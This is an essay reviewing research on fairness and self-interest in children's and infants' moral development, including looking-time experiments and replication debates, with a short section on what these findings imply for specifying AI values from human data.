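# Fairness and self-interest in moral development, and what they imply for specifying the values of machines

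## The question and the ideas it needs

Moral development is the part of psychology that studies how people come to judge right and wrong as they grow up. Fairness in dividing things is one of its oldest subjects, and researchers keep finding that young children object more to getting less than others than to getting more. In *I had so much it didn't seem fair* (Blake and McAuliffe, 2011), most 4- to 7-year-olds turned down a split of one candy for themselves and four for a stranger, though refusing left both children with nothing. Few at those ages turned down the reverse, and only the 8-year-olds regularly refused both. In *When Getting Something Good is Bad*, Lobue, Nishida and colleagues gave unequal numbers of stickers to pairs of children aged 3 to 5. The child with fewer tended to look unhappy, and the child with more tended to look pleased.

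Blake and McAuliffe suggest that what children view as fair is "biased towards ultimate self-interest". This phrase can mean at least four things, which is partly why it is easy to agree with. All four fit the child with the sweets, but they differ on whether she has an impartial standard, one she would apply the same way whichever side of the division she was on.

### Four claims about fairness and self-interest

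**Selective use** of fairness means invoking it when it helps you and keeping quiet when it does not. On this reading, the child thinks four against one is unfair whoever gets the four, but she brings it up only when she is short. The evidence would be that she says nothing while she holds the four sweets, but says the split is unfair when asked directly. Selectivity can also depend on group membership. Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken point out in *The developmental origins of fairness* that children may apply even a norm they have internalised only to members of their own group.

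In **self-serving judgement**, self-interest changes what a person believes is fair. The child with four sweets says the split is fair, and she means it. To support this, an experimenter would randomly assign people to opposite sides of a dispute, give everyone the same facts, and find that the two sides come to disagree about the fair outcome. It is hard to show that these views are sincere, because someone whose belief has shifted may say the same thing as someone who is lying. One remedy is to give people a reason to answer honestly, such as a reward for correctly guessing what a neutral judge would decide.

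A person can also give an impartial standard **low weight**, which means they hold it and report it accurately but don't follow it because they would have to give up too much. The sign of this is a mismatch, which the person can predict, between what they say is right and what they do. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged 3 to 8 said that the right thing was to share half of a set of stickers. Only the 7- and 8-year-olds did so, and younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more. Psychologists call this mismatch the knowledge-behaviour gap.

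**Fairness as a tool.** The most cynical claim is that people use the standard of fairness only to serve themselves, either to get a bigger share or to look good. Evidence that people stop acting fairly whenever it brings them no return would support this claim. So would evidence that they will give something up to stay ahead of others. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* describes children who sought an advantage over others and who may, in some contexts, give up something of their own to keep it. A person who accepts a loss to keep a division fair when nobody will ever find out would be evidence against the claim.

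The word "only" matters in that last claim. Natural selection may have favoured a concern for fairness because fair individuals benefited from their reputations, but people who inherited the concern could still care about fairness for its own sake, much as parents love their children without thinking about their genes. *Beyond "to Share or Not to Share"* proposes that the function of fairness is to signal one's impartiality to others. That could be right about the function without settling what motivates people to be fair.

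Selective use and low weight both presuppose that the child has an impartial standard. Self-serving judgement allows for a standard that shifts under pressure, and according to the tool claim, the child has no impartial standard at all. More than one of these accounts could be true of the same person, at different ages or when different things are at stake.

Alternatively, the protest may have nothing to do with fairness, and one sweet may simply look paltry next to four. Blake and McAuliffe raise this possibility and propose checking it by taking the other child away and seeing whether the first still refuses the smaller pile. A complaint of "no fair" also need not express a moral judgement. DeJong (2026), writing for Michigan State University, reports two studies in which 4-year-olds did not clearly treat unfairness as a moral violation unless the researchers spelled out the harm.

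### Impartiality and the swap test

Impartiality means judging a case the same way whoever occupies each position in it, oneself included. That gives a simple test. Take a division, exchange the people, leave everything else as it was, and ask for the verdict again. If V(a, b) stands for the verdict when person a is in the first position and person b in the second, an impartial judge satisfies

V(a, b) = V(b, a)

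in every case, including those where a is the judge. The child with the sweets appears to fail. With her friend in the four-sweet position the verdict is "unfair", and with herself there it is silence. (Only "appears", because under selective use her silence hides a verdict that would have passed.)

Philosophers define impartiality more carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in a certain respect toward a certain group if which members gain or lose has no influence on what the person does in that respect. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a respect and a group. A professor with five children may care for all five alike and judge all the applicants for a job alike on merit, while still putting her own children before the applicants when someone needs feeding. For questions about self-interest,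 the group has to include the person judging. Adam Smith put the same demand in terms of imagination, saying that two parties to a conflict must "change our positions" and look at it as a third person with no tie to either would.

The result of the swap test depends on which facts count as part of a person's position. Suppose Ana rakes twice as many leaves as Ben and gets twice the pay. If the raking is part of the position, the swap makes Ben the harder worker, and a judge who would then give him the double share passes the test. If "being Ana" were part of the position, every verdict would pass, so the test would rule nothing out. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and many disagreements about fairness are about that decision.

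Passing the test also doesn't make a decision right. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent who has promised a family heirloom to one of two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is impartial between the sons but ignores the promise. A rule that the oldest takes everything would also pass, provided its defender would still accept it if she were the youngest. Some favouritism passes too, because a rule that lets every parent put their own children first gives each parent the same permission.

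Equality is a different property. A court that gave every accused person a year in jail, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally, but hardly anyone would call it fair. Ana's double pay is unequal but impartial. People just as commonly choose equality for partial reasons. If Ben presses for an even split because it pays him more than his raking would, he would drop it had he raked more. *Fairness as partiality aversion* (2014) reports from experiments that children would rather throw a resource away than hand it out by a procedure that favoured someone, which suggests that they may be worried less about unequal amounts than about favouritism.

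Writers use "impartiality" in different senses. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine about experiments done with the psychologist Liane Young applies the word only to divisions that ignore people's circumstances, and contrasts these with giving by need. Under the swap test, a division by need can also be impartial.

### Rules of division, and where the judge stands

Three rules turn up again and again in this research. Equality gives the same to each. Equity gives in proportion to contribution. Need gives more to whoever lacks more. If Ana and Ben have 12 sweets to divide after the raking, equality gives 6 and 6, and equity gives Ana 8 and Ben 4. If Ben has had no lunch, need tilts the split toward him by some amount that the rule alone does not fix. (Some researchers draw the lines elsewhere: Rizzo and Killen (2016), in *Children's understanding of equity in the context of inequality*,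 use "equity" for allocations that correct an existing inequality, which comes closer to need.)

Each rule passes the swap test when applied consistently, but the choice among them may not. Ana can argue for equity this week because she raked more, and for need next week because she skipped lunch. Both principles are respectable, and she can favor herself without breaking either by choosing which one to apply. A single verdict is therefore poor evidence of impartiality, so researchers vary who gains while keeping the facts the same.

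The crudest way to vary the judge's stake is to remove it. In a third-party case the person judging or dividing gets nothing, while in a first-party case that person stands to gain or lose. Blake and colleagues note that researchers have typically measured children's knowledge of fairness with third-party questions because these remove the child's own interest, and that looking-time experiments test a version of the same question in infants. Comparing the two kinds of case is a practical form of the swap test. If a child says two strangers should get half each but that she herself should get more than half, her interest has probably affected her judgement. If she says half both times but keeps more, it has affected only her conduct. A third-party judge can still be partial towards a friend or a group. The philosopher Cullity (2013), in *Impartiality*, lists loyalties and preferences alongside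 interests among the things that can unduly influence a deliberation.

The standard first-party task is the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a resource to give another. In a typical version for children, a child gets 10 stickers and may keep them all or give some to a child she doesn't know and will never meet. Equal splits become more common with age, and children of 6 and under tend to favour themselves. The number of stickers a child keeps is hard to interpret. A child who keeps eight might think eight is fair, or might think five is fair but want eight. Giving half is also ambiguous, because it is both fair and generous. Blake and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a reason to use the inequity game, in which a child accepts or refuses a fixed division and refusing benefits nobody.

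### From stage theories to the question of what is innate

For much of the twentieth century, the accepted view was that children construct morality slowly. Jean Piaget, in 1932, and later Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that young children go through a stage of confusing morality with convention. William Damon, who studied sharing in the 1970s, found that 4-year-olds often confused what was fair with what they wanted. On the classic timetable, children endorsed equal outcomes no earlier than 5 or 6 and recognised merit and need only at about 11 or 12. Later work has revised most of these ages. Elliot Turiel challenged the claim that young children confuse morality with convention, and Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that 3- and 4-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if adults had allowed it. Blake and colleagues put an explicit grasp of merit at about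 3. The change is partly due to method, since Lobue and colleagues observe that the older studies relied mostly on what children could say, which often underestimates what they know. These findings have weakened the case for the sequence of stages, but some researchers still hold Piaget's broader idea that children work out morality from their dealings with other people. Others hold that children inherit it or absorb it from their parents.

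The word "innate" is ambiguous, which is a problem for people who conclude that fairness is innate because it appears early in childhood. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging through development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He complained that researchers find evidence for one meaning and then assume another. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 proposed definitions and thought eight of them worth keeping. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes as highly unreliable the popular chain of inference from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "this does not depend on learning". Northcott and Piccinini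 defend the concept in *Conceived This Way*, treating innateness as a matter of degree, according to how far factors inside the organism at its origin cause the trait.

For fairness, the useful meaning of "innate" is close to the one the philosopher Richard Samuels insists on, which is "unlearned". More exactly, a trait is innate if it develops without being learned from experience of its particular subject matter, which for fairness is sharing and dividing. Such a trait need not be present at birth, and later experience may still change it.

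Early appearance is weak evidence for innateness in this sense. Beards appear late, but nobody learns to grow one. Young birds form an attachment to a parent very early, and Bateson's work on this imprinting showed that early traits often depend on particular features of the surroundings. Infants' expectations about fairness may depend on their surroundings too. According to Blake and colleagues, 15-month-olds expected equal divisions in an experiment where 12-month-olds did not, and by 15 months children have had many chances to see food shared at meals. Blake and colleagues conclude that the principles of fairness may have an innate basis and that the contribution of observation still needs study. The age of onset alone doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

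A separate question is where the self-interested tilt comes from. Blake and McAuliffe doubt that children are born refusing to get less, since the youngest hesitated over such offers and refused them less often than older children did. They suggest that children learn to refuse, but that evolution may have left them with a learning bias that makes refusing a worse share easier to pick up than refusing a better one.

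### Why the source of a judgement matters for machines

Value specification means deciding what an AI system should aim at or respect, and encoding the answer through rules, examples or human feedback. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the hope behind it as being that a system with the right values will act acceptably even when nobody can predict what it will do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, which makes those values hard to write out by hand. The alternatives are to ask people for their values or to infer them from what people choose, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper also describes value sensitive design, whose proponents would have the stakeholders in each domain supply the values, but stakeholders are almost by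 definition first parties, with their own interests in the outcome.

It makes a practical difference which of the four claims is true, and of whom. If people use fairness selectively, a system trained on complaints will get most of its data from people who got less and very little from people who got too much. If self-interest shifts the judgement itself, asking the people who benefited will not help, and third-party judgements are better training data. If people hold a sound standard but give it low weight, their statements are a better guide than their behaviour, and a system that learns from their choices will learn to give fairness little weight too. If fairness is only a tool, no amount of human data contains an impartial standard, and designers who want one will have to argue for it on other grounds.

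## What infants expect when someone divides things between others

Infants can't say whether a division is fair, so over the past fifteen years psychologists have shown them divisions between two other parties and timed how long the infants looked at the result. If infants expect equal shares in these third-party cases, people may have some standard of fairness before self-interest has had much chance to distort it. The strength of this evidence depends on what looking times can show.

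### From looking times to expectations

Psychologists call the method violation of expectation. Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), in *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?*, used a typical version with 48 infants aged 19 months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, while the parent kept quiet with eyes closed. Two identical giraffe puppets stuck out of the back wall and danced. An experimenter opened a window at the side, brought in a tray with two toys and announced them, and the giraffes shouted "Yay, yay!" She put the toys down one at a time, either one in front of each giraffe or both in front of the same giraffe. Then she left, and the giraffes looked down at their mats and stayed still.

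Two hidden observers, who don't know the hypothesis, then record how long the infant keeps looking at the motionless scene, and only this looking time counts. The trial ends when the infant looks away for a second and a half, or after a minute of looking. Each infant saw three equal and three unequal divisions, with toy ducks, cookies and toy cars. On average the infants looked at the unequal result for 19.5 seconds and at the equal one for 13.4, and 12 of the 16 who saw this version looked longer at the unequal one.

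The researchers infer surprise from the longer look, and an expectation of equal shares from the surprise. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, explain that this inference needs control conditions because infants may look longer for other reasons. For instance, they might just like lopsided scenes, such as a stage with two ducks on one side and none on the other. So Sloane and colleagues showed 16 other infants the same events with giraffes that never moved or spoke. Those infants looked at the unequal scene for 14.5 seconds and the equal one for 16.9, a difference that was not reliable.

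Infants might also expect two similar creatures to have a similar number of things, however they got them. To test this, Sloane and colleagues had another 16 infants watch the experimenter lift covers off the mats to reveal toys already there. The giraffes danced and shouted as before, but the infants looked about equally long at both results (15.2 seconds for unequal, 16.6 for equal).

The infants looked longer only when someone handed things out unevenly to creatures that seemed to be alive. In the controls, they didn't look longer at an uneven picture or when they discovered that one giraffe had more.

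It is less clear what kind of expectation this is. In *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville (2018) point out that infants may have learned how often people split things equally, or may see an unequal split as breaking a social norm. Looking times are consistent with both explanations. The two differ because a person can expect something, such as a late train, without thinking it ought to happen. Surian and colleagues believe that infants have a concept of justice, but accept that a judgement of fairness carries a sense of obligation that an expectation may lack.

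### Crackers, chores and choices in the second year

The basic finding doesn't depend on puppets. In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed 47 infants films of a woman giving crackers or milk to two other women. A black screen hid the amounts until a still picture showed the outcome, which was either equal (two crackers or five ounces of milk each) or unequal (three crackers and one, or eight ounces and two). The infants looked at the unequal outcomes for 10.6 seconds on average and at the equal ones for 8.1. When they saw the same food without the people, the difference disappeared (7.1 and 7.4 seconds).

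Schmidt and Sommerville then gave the infants a chance to share. Each infant picked one of two toys, a Lego brick or a doctor figure, and received the other one as well. A stranger then asked for a toy. Of the 38 infants with usable results, 12 handed over the toy they had picked, 14 handed over the other one, and 12 gave nothing. Schmidt and Sommerville call the infants who gave up their favourite "altruistic sharers" and those who gave up the other toy "selfish sharers". Eleven of the 12 altruistic sharers had looked longer at the unequal division, but only 2 of the 14 selfish sharers had. (The infants who gave nothing showed no clear pattern, and many of them seemed to be afraid of the stranger.)

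That association is striking for such small groups, and Schmidt and Sommerville conclude that evaluating other people's conduct and behaving well oneself develop together. But the selfish sharers are puzzling, because 12 of the 14 looked longer at the *equal* outcome. If they had simply lacked an expectation, about half should have looked longer at each outcome. Schmidt and Sommerville had designed the woman's movement towards the person who got more to take 15 per cent longer than the other movement, and they suggest that the selfish sharers attended to this physical cue and so expected unequal amounts. For this to be right, 15-month-olds would have to notice a rather small difference in timing, and the idea needs its own test.

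It's also doubtful that the sharing task measured fairness. When an infant with two toys gives one to a stranger, each ends up with one, whichever toy the infant gives. The selfish sharers therefore divided the toys as equally, by number, as the altruistic ones. The two groups differed in how generous they were about which toy to keep.

Sloane and colleagues tested whether 54 infants aged 21 months expected equal rewards regardless of who had worked. The infants watched two women play with a pile of foam toys. An experimenter asked the women to tidy up, promised them a sticker for doing it, and left. Some infants then saw both women put toys away, while others saw one woman do all the work as the other kept playing. The experimenter returned, looked into each woman's transparent box and gave both women a sticker. Infants looked for 58.4 seconds when only one woman had worked, against 30.2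 seconds when both had. The result was similar when the experimenter hadn't promised a sticker (66.9 and 38.3 seconds). But when the experimenter couldn't see into the boxes, and so couldn't tell who had worked, infants looked about equally long whether one woman had worked or both had (33.9 and 38.8 seconds).

Infants expected giraffes with a windfall to get one item each, but giving one each to a worker and an idler went against their expectations. Each of these averages comes from only nine infants. The experiment also doesn't show that infants expect equity in the full sense, because the idler had contributed nothing. A simpler rule, that people who don't help don't get a sticker, would produce the same looking times.

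These findings don't show that infants like fair people. To test that, Geraci and Surian (2011), in *The developmental roots of fairness*, combined looking times with a choice. Infants aged 12 to 18 months watched cartoons in which one animal, such as a bear, split two items equally between a donkey and a cow, and another, such as a lion, split them unequally. When invited to pick up one of the two distributors, the infants tended to take the fair one. Lucca and colleagues made choosing take more effort. Fourteen 13-month-olds and sixteen 17-month-olds had to leave their parent's lap, crawl or walk to one of two boxes, each beneath a film of a different woman, and reach in for a toy. At both ages, they mostly went to the woman who had divided things 3:3 rather than the one who had divided them 5:1. Lucca and colleagues argue that choosing demands more than looking because the infant has to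 rank one person above another.

### The dispute about the first year

Researchers broadly agree about what infants of 15 months and over expect, but disagree about when the expectation begins. The starting age matters because infants who have the expectation very early have had less time to learn it.

Ziv and Sommerville (2016), in *Developmental differences in infants’ fairness expectations*, tested 150 infants between 6 and 15 months old, using 2:2 and 3:1 splits. The 6- and 9-month-olds looked equally at both outcomes. Among the 12- to 15-month-olds, infants with older siblings looked longer at the unequal outcome, and infants without them tended not to. Around the age when infants begin to expect equal division, those who had begun to share things in everyday life were more likely to show this expectation. Ziv and Sommerville see this as evidence that infants acquire the expectation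 partly through experience.

Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, suspected that the younger infants had trouble with the quantities. Meristo and colleagues had already found that 10-month-olds expected equal division when two items were split 1:1 or 2:0, and the easier split seemed a likelier explanation than the extra month of age. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues therefore ran the puppet show with two cookies, in three experiments with 40 9-month-olds each and a fourth with 40 4-month-olds. Each infant saw only one division, so every figure below is an average over ten infants.

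| Age and event | Unequal division (seconds) | Equal division (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, two cookies, lively puppets | 23.0 | 14.1 |
| 9 months, two cookies, lifeless puppets | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| 9 months, covers removed, then two cookies handed out | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| 9 months, covers removed to reveal two cookies | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| 9 months, two cookies, delivered on mats | 22.8 | 15.4 |
| 9 months, four cookies (3:1 or 2:2), delivered on mats | 17.8 | 20.6 |
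| 4 months, two cookies, lively puppets | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| 4 months, two cookies, lifeless puppets | 16.0 | 15.6 |

The 9-month-olds looked longer at a 2:0 split in all three versions, whether or not they had older siblings. An experimenter who hands both cookies to one puppet also ignores the other, and infants might react to that rather than to the unequal split. To test for this, she set out the cookies first and then slid a mat to each puppet, which gave both the same attention. The infants still looked longer at the 2:0 split, but they did not look longer at an unequal split of four cookies.

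Both camps can therefore agree that 9-month-olds don't react to a 3:1 split. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think that infants expect fairness from very early on but can at first apply this expectation only in simple cases. Four items may be too many for young infants to follow. They may register whether each puppet got something but not how much, or they may notice a difference in amounts only when it is large. Testing them with a 7:1 split would help to decide, since success would favour the last explanation. On this view, older siblings give infants practice at comparing amounts, which a 3:1 split requires, rather than teaching them to expect fairness.

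According to the rival view, which Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues call the shift hypothesis, infants learn from life with parents and siblings that people usually get equal shares, and they start to expect this at about 10 months. A reaction at 4 months would be hard to reconcile with that timing, though it wouldn't by itself rule out learning.

The result for 4-month-olds looks fragile because it depends heavily on the ten who saw an equal division between lively puppets. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues excluded infants who looked until the 45-second limit and infants whose looking times were extreme. These rules removed six infants who had watched that event, four of them at the limit. Excluding them may be justified, since an infant who stares until the limit may have stopped paying attention to the cookies. But long looks at an equal division are the opposite of what the hypothesis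 predicts. If just the four infants at the limit were included, at 45 seconds each, the average for the equal division would rise from 12 seconds to about 21, not far below the 25 for the unequal one.

Other evidence on young infants is mixed. In the choice task that Geraci and Surian used, 10-month-olds chose at random between the fair and the unfair animal. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues attribute this to the large number of characters, which included a chicken that fetched the items. Surian and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which distributors tried but failed to divide things. Infants of 9 and even 4 months favoured the one who had tried to be fair.

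Even if the early results hold up, young infants may expect only that everyone gets something, not that everyone gets an equal share. A 2:0 split violates both expectations, but a 3:1 split violates only the expectation of equal shares, and 9-month-olds didn't react to it.

### Where infants expect favouritism

By the second year, other expectations can override the expectation of fairness. In *Infants expect ingroup support to override fairness when resources are limited*, Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon (2018) showed children of 1.5 and 2.5 years a puppet with items to give to two others, one from its own group and one from another group. The children expected the puppet to be fair when there were as many items as puppets, but to favor its own group when there were fewer.

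Bian told Stanford News (2018) that children of this age are "already capable of sophisticated moral computations". Perhaps they are, but the children may also just have been predicting what the puppet would do. Many people put their own group first when there isn't enough for everyone, and the children could have expected this favouritism without approving of it.

Two further findings that Surian and colleagues review also look like predictions of how people will behave. In one experiment, 10-month-olds expected someone to divide things fairly after seeing her help another person, but not after seeing her hinder someone. Surian and colleagues take this to mean that infants form a view of a person's moral character. That seems right, but someone who has just been nasty still ought to share fairly, so an expectation that lapses when she misbehaves can't simply be a rule about what people ought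 to do. In the other, toddlers looked longer when a distributor favoured a subordinate character over a dominant one. They may have expected the dominant one to get more or, as Surian and colleagues suggest, they may have been waiting to see how it would react to getting less.

*I pick you* (Burns and Sommerville, 2014) measured infants' own choices between a fair and an unfair person. Forty white 15-month-olds watched two women hand out toys, one always dividing them 2:2 and the other always 3:1. The experimenters packed the containers beforehand, and the women shut their eyes before the lids came off, so neither knew whether she was the fair one and could not reveal it by acting more warmly. The experimenters then recorded which woman the infant went to when both offered identical toys, and later when both sat on the floor stacking blocks. When both women were white, an average of 72 per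 cent of choices went to the fair one. When the fair woman was Asian and the unfair one white, the figure was 57 per cent, which is not reliably different from chance.

Burns and Sommerville suggest that race and fairness compete to influence infants' choices. The simplest version of that explanation is hard to reconcile with their second experiment, which tested another 40 white infants and used one white and one Asian recipient. Infants who could choose a fair white woman over an unfair Asian one did so only 45 per cent of the time, even though race and fairness should both have favoured her.

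The race of the recipient who got more seemed to matter more. Infants chose the fair woman 59 per cent of the time when the unfair one had favoured the Asian recipient, and 42 per cent when she had favoured the white one. This evidence is weak. Burns and Sommerville used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on the stricter two-tailed test. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance. Since all the infants were white, the experiment also can't distinguish a preference for one's own group from a preference for white people.

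Burns and Sommerville also raise a more basic doubt about what infants' choices show. Infants may choose the fair woman because they approve of her, or because they expect to get more from her later. An infant about to accept a toy has something to gain from picking the right person, so a preference for fair people could be self-interested.

The looking-time experiments avoid that problem, because the infant gains and loses nothing whatever the experimenter does with the ducks. For the same reason, they don't show how the infant herself would behave. An infant who stares when one giraffe gets both ducks might still keep both if she were dividing them. Sloane and colleagues varied which giraffe got both toys and found that it made no reliable difference, so the infants passed a modest version of the swap test, between two identical strangers. The harder version would put the infant in one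 of the two positions. Sloane and colleagues also left open whether infants expect other people to be selfish when they divide things between themselves and someone else.

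## Whether the infant findings show an innate moral sense

Nativists about morality hold that children start with some moral knowledge and build the rest on it. The infant experiments support this view only if the effect meets three conditions. It must be real, so that other laboratories can replicate it. It must be unlearned, rather than picked up from seeing people share. And it must be moral, rather than just an expectation about what people will do or a preference for friendly company. People on both sides often argue as if evidence on one of these conditions settled the other two.

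### A core concept of justice

Psychologists use the term "core knowledge" for a few concepts, such as object, number and agent, that infants seem to have very early and use to learn other things. Surian and colleagues propose adding justice to the list. They start from a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will "to render to each his due", and find four features in it. Justice is impartial, because it applies a rule rather than being arbitrary. It involves agents, so a flood can be terrible without being unfair. It is obligatory, so people may demand it rather than beg for it. And people usually appeal to it when they have conflicting claims.

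They think the evidence is strongest for impartiality and agency. Besides the experiments with ducks and crackers, they describe one about procedure, in which two puppets each asked for help opening a box. A fair helper made both wait the same amount of time. An unfair helper responded to one immediately and left the other to ask three or five times. Toddlers looked longer at the unfair helper, even though both puppets eventually got help.

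The evidence for agency includes the control conditions with lifeless recipients and experiments that vary what a distributor intends or what an onlooker knows. In one, 10-month-olds watched a distributor give a strawberry to one character and then fail to deliver a second strawberry, which was meant either for the other character or for the same one again. The outcome was the same in both versions, but the infants looked longer when a third character approached the distributor who had tried to be unfair. In another experiment, 10-month-olds seemed surprised when someone rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that person had been able to see the division.

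A sense of obligation is much harder to test. Surian and colleagues cite 9-month-olds who looked longer when a third party hit a fair distributor with a stick than when it hit an unfair one. They also cite 17-month-olds who expected a leader to step in when a group member took more than its share, but didn't expect this of a character who wasn't the leader. They say these findings support a sense of obligation "only weakly", because people also reward and punish out of liking or dislike, or to control what others do.

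Some of this evidence is also ambiguous. In one experiment, infants saw a fair and an unfair distributor side by side while hearing a voice praise or scold. The 15-month-olds looked longer at the unfair distributor when they heard praise, and the 13-month-olds did so when they heard scolding. The first result is interpreted as noticing a mismatch between the voice and the distributor, and the second as noticing a match. Both interpretations could be right, but neither result gives much support to a hypothesis that could explain either one.

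Nobody has yet shown that conflicting claims affect infants' evaluations of fairness. Surian and colleagues suspect that conflict may be only the usual setting for justice, not part of the concept. They are more cautious than some of their allies, and call the evidence as a whole "neither unequivocal nor conclusive". The psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her collaborators credit infants with principles of fairness, harm avoidance, loyalty to the group and respect for authority, and say that infants understand these as obligations. Surian and colleagues offer their concept as something that theory lacks, because a principle that people ought to act fairly is useless to someone with no idea of what fair means. Other researchers who believe in core knowledge exclude justice from it. Susan Carey, whom Surian and colleagues quote, lists justice alongside electrons and the number 3,462,179 as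 things that evolution gave us no built-in detector for.

### Replications of helping, but not of sharing

The largest attempt to repeat any of the "moral baby" findings tested infants' responses to helping and hindering, and did not involve dividing anything. It used the hill show that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom made famous in 2007. One character struggles to climb a hill, a helper pushes it up, and a hinderer pushes it down. The infant then chooses between the helper and the hinderer. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca and a large team, reports the attempt, which was the fourth project of the ManyBabies consortium. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents followed one preregistered protocol. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and analysed data from 567 of them.

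Of the infants who saw the social version, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. In a control version with a lifeless object in place of the climber, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures didn't differ reliably from each other. The team concluded that the preference in the hill show is weaker or develops later than earlier experiments had suggested, or doesn't exist.

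*Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint that updates an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), reports a different result. It combines 181 published and unpublished effect sizes from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, and includes preferences for characters who comfort others or act fairly as well as for helpers. On average, 64 per cent of infants preferred the kinder character (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68). The preference was much the same across ages and types of scenario.

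These two results don't sit well together. If about half of the 567 infants in the ManyBabies analysis saw the social version, the margin of error on the 49 per cent is roughly six points either way, so a true rate of 64 per cent in the hill show is very unlikely. The meta-analysis itself contains a warning, because experiments with larger samples found smaller effects. That is the pattern one would expect if small experiments reached other researchers mainly when they worked, although the preprint's authors looked for publication bias and detected none. They also found that the effect depended on whether infants watched a live show or a film. For the hill show I would be inclined to trust the ManyBabies figure, since 

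the laboratories fixed their method beforehand and reported what they got. For kind characters in general, a modest preference that some procedures bring out and others don't fits both sets of results.

Both results provide little direct evidence about fair division. An infant who reaches for a hinderer might still expect two giraffes to get a duck each, because the fairness experiments involve dividing rather than helping and measure looking rather than reaching. But the failure is a reason for caution about those experiments, which also rely mostly on small groups of infants in single laboratories.

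Psychologists have kept checking the helping experiments. In another, a puppet tries to open a box, and a second puppet helps while a third gets in the way. In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn reported that 75 per cent of 9-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reported two replications by separate groups of experimenters, and neither found a reliable preference. *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?* (Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2026) added two conceptual replications, which test the same idea with altered methods, and a meta-analysis of studies that used this procedure.

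Experiments on fair division have had no comparable scrutiny. Surian and colleagues list multi-laboratory replication among the work still to do, and no such study seems to have appeared. Several research groups have used puppets, cartoons and films of real people and found the basic effect in toddlers. The finding therefore seems more secure for the second year of life than for the first, where the evidence is thinner and results differ between laboratories.

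### Five days old

Even an effect that replicates might be learned, and testing younger infants limits how much they could have learned. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on five-day-old infants. Each newborn had two minutes, split over two trials, to look at a pair of looping films shown side by side. The films showed faceless grey balls. In the first experiment, one ball moved towards another in one film and away from it in the other. The second experiment used a simplified hill show, in which one ball tried twice to get up a slope and another ball then pushed it to the top or to the bottom. In the control versions, the ball being acted on never moved by itself. A third experiment repeated the helping and hindering films with new infants.

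| What the newborns saw | Kinder event (seconds) | Less kind event (seconds) | Looked longer at the kinder event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoidance | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

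Chance is a poor explanation for the result in 42 of 54 newborns, although one team tested them all. In the second experiment, the preference for helping appeared only in the first minute, when infants in the control group did the reverse and looked longer at the ball going down. The third experiment has no control group because Geraci was changing universities and lost access to newborns.

Hamlin, who co-led the work, says in the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that the result "could be telling us something really important about human nature". It could, since five days is hardly enough time to learn about helping, but the newborns may have noticed something quite simple. When one ball helps another, both move up the slope, and when it hinders, they move in opposite directions. A newborn who likes to watch things move the same way would look longer at helping, and the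 control films don't exclude this because the inert ball has no direction of its own. Geraci and colleagues accept that infants may be responding to characters who align with one another, and leave open whether the earliest responses are moral. Their first experiment also suggests a non-moral explanation, because films of approach and avoidance, which they describe as clearly non-moral, produced as large a difference as helping and hindering did.

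The newborns also weren't tested on fairness, since they didn't see anyone divide goods. The youngest infants with a positive result for fairness are 4-month-olds, and that looking-time result depended heavily on which infants the researchers excluded.

By the end of their first year, infants have had plenty of chances to learn from other people, and some evidence suggests that they do. In Ziv and Sommerville's study, infants with older siblings were ahead of others in expecting equal shares. Pereira (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes research in which 12-month-olds judged people's moral character, and those who had daily contact with both siblings and others at daycare did this better. But families who use daycare may differ in other ways, and contact with others could help infants use an ability they already have.

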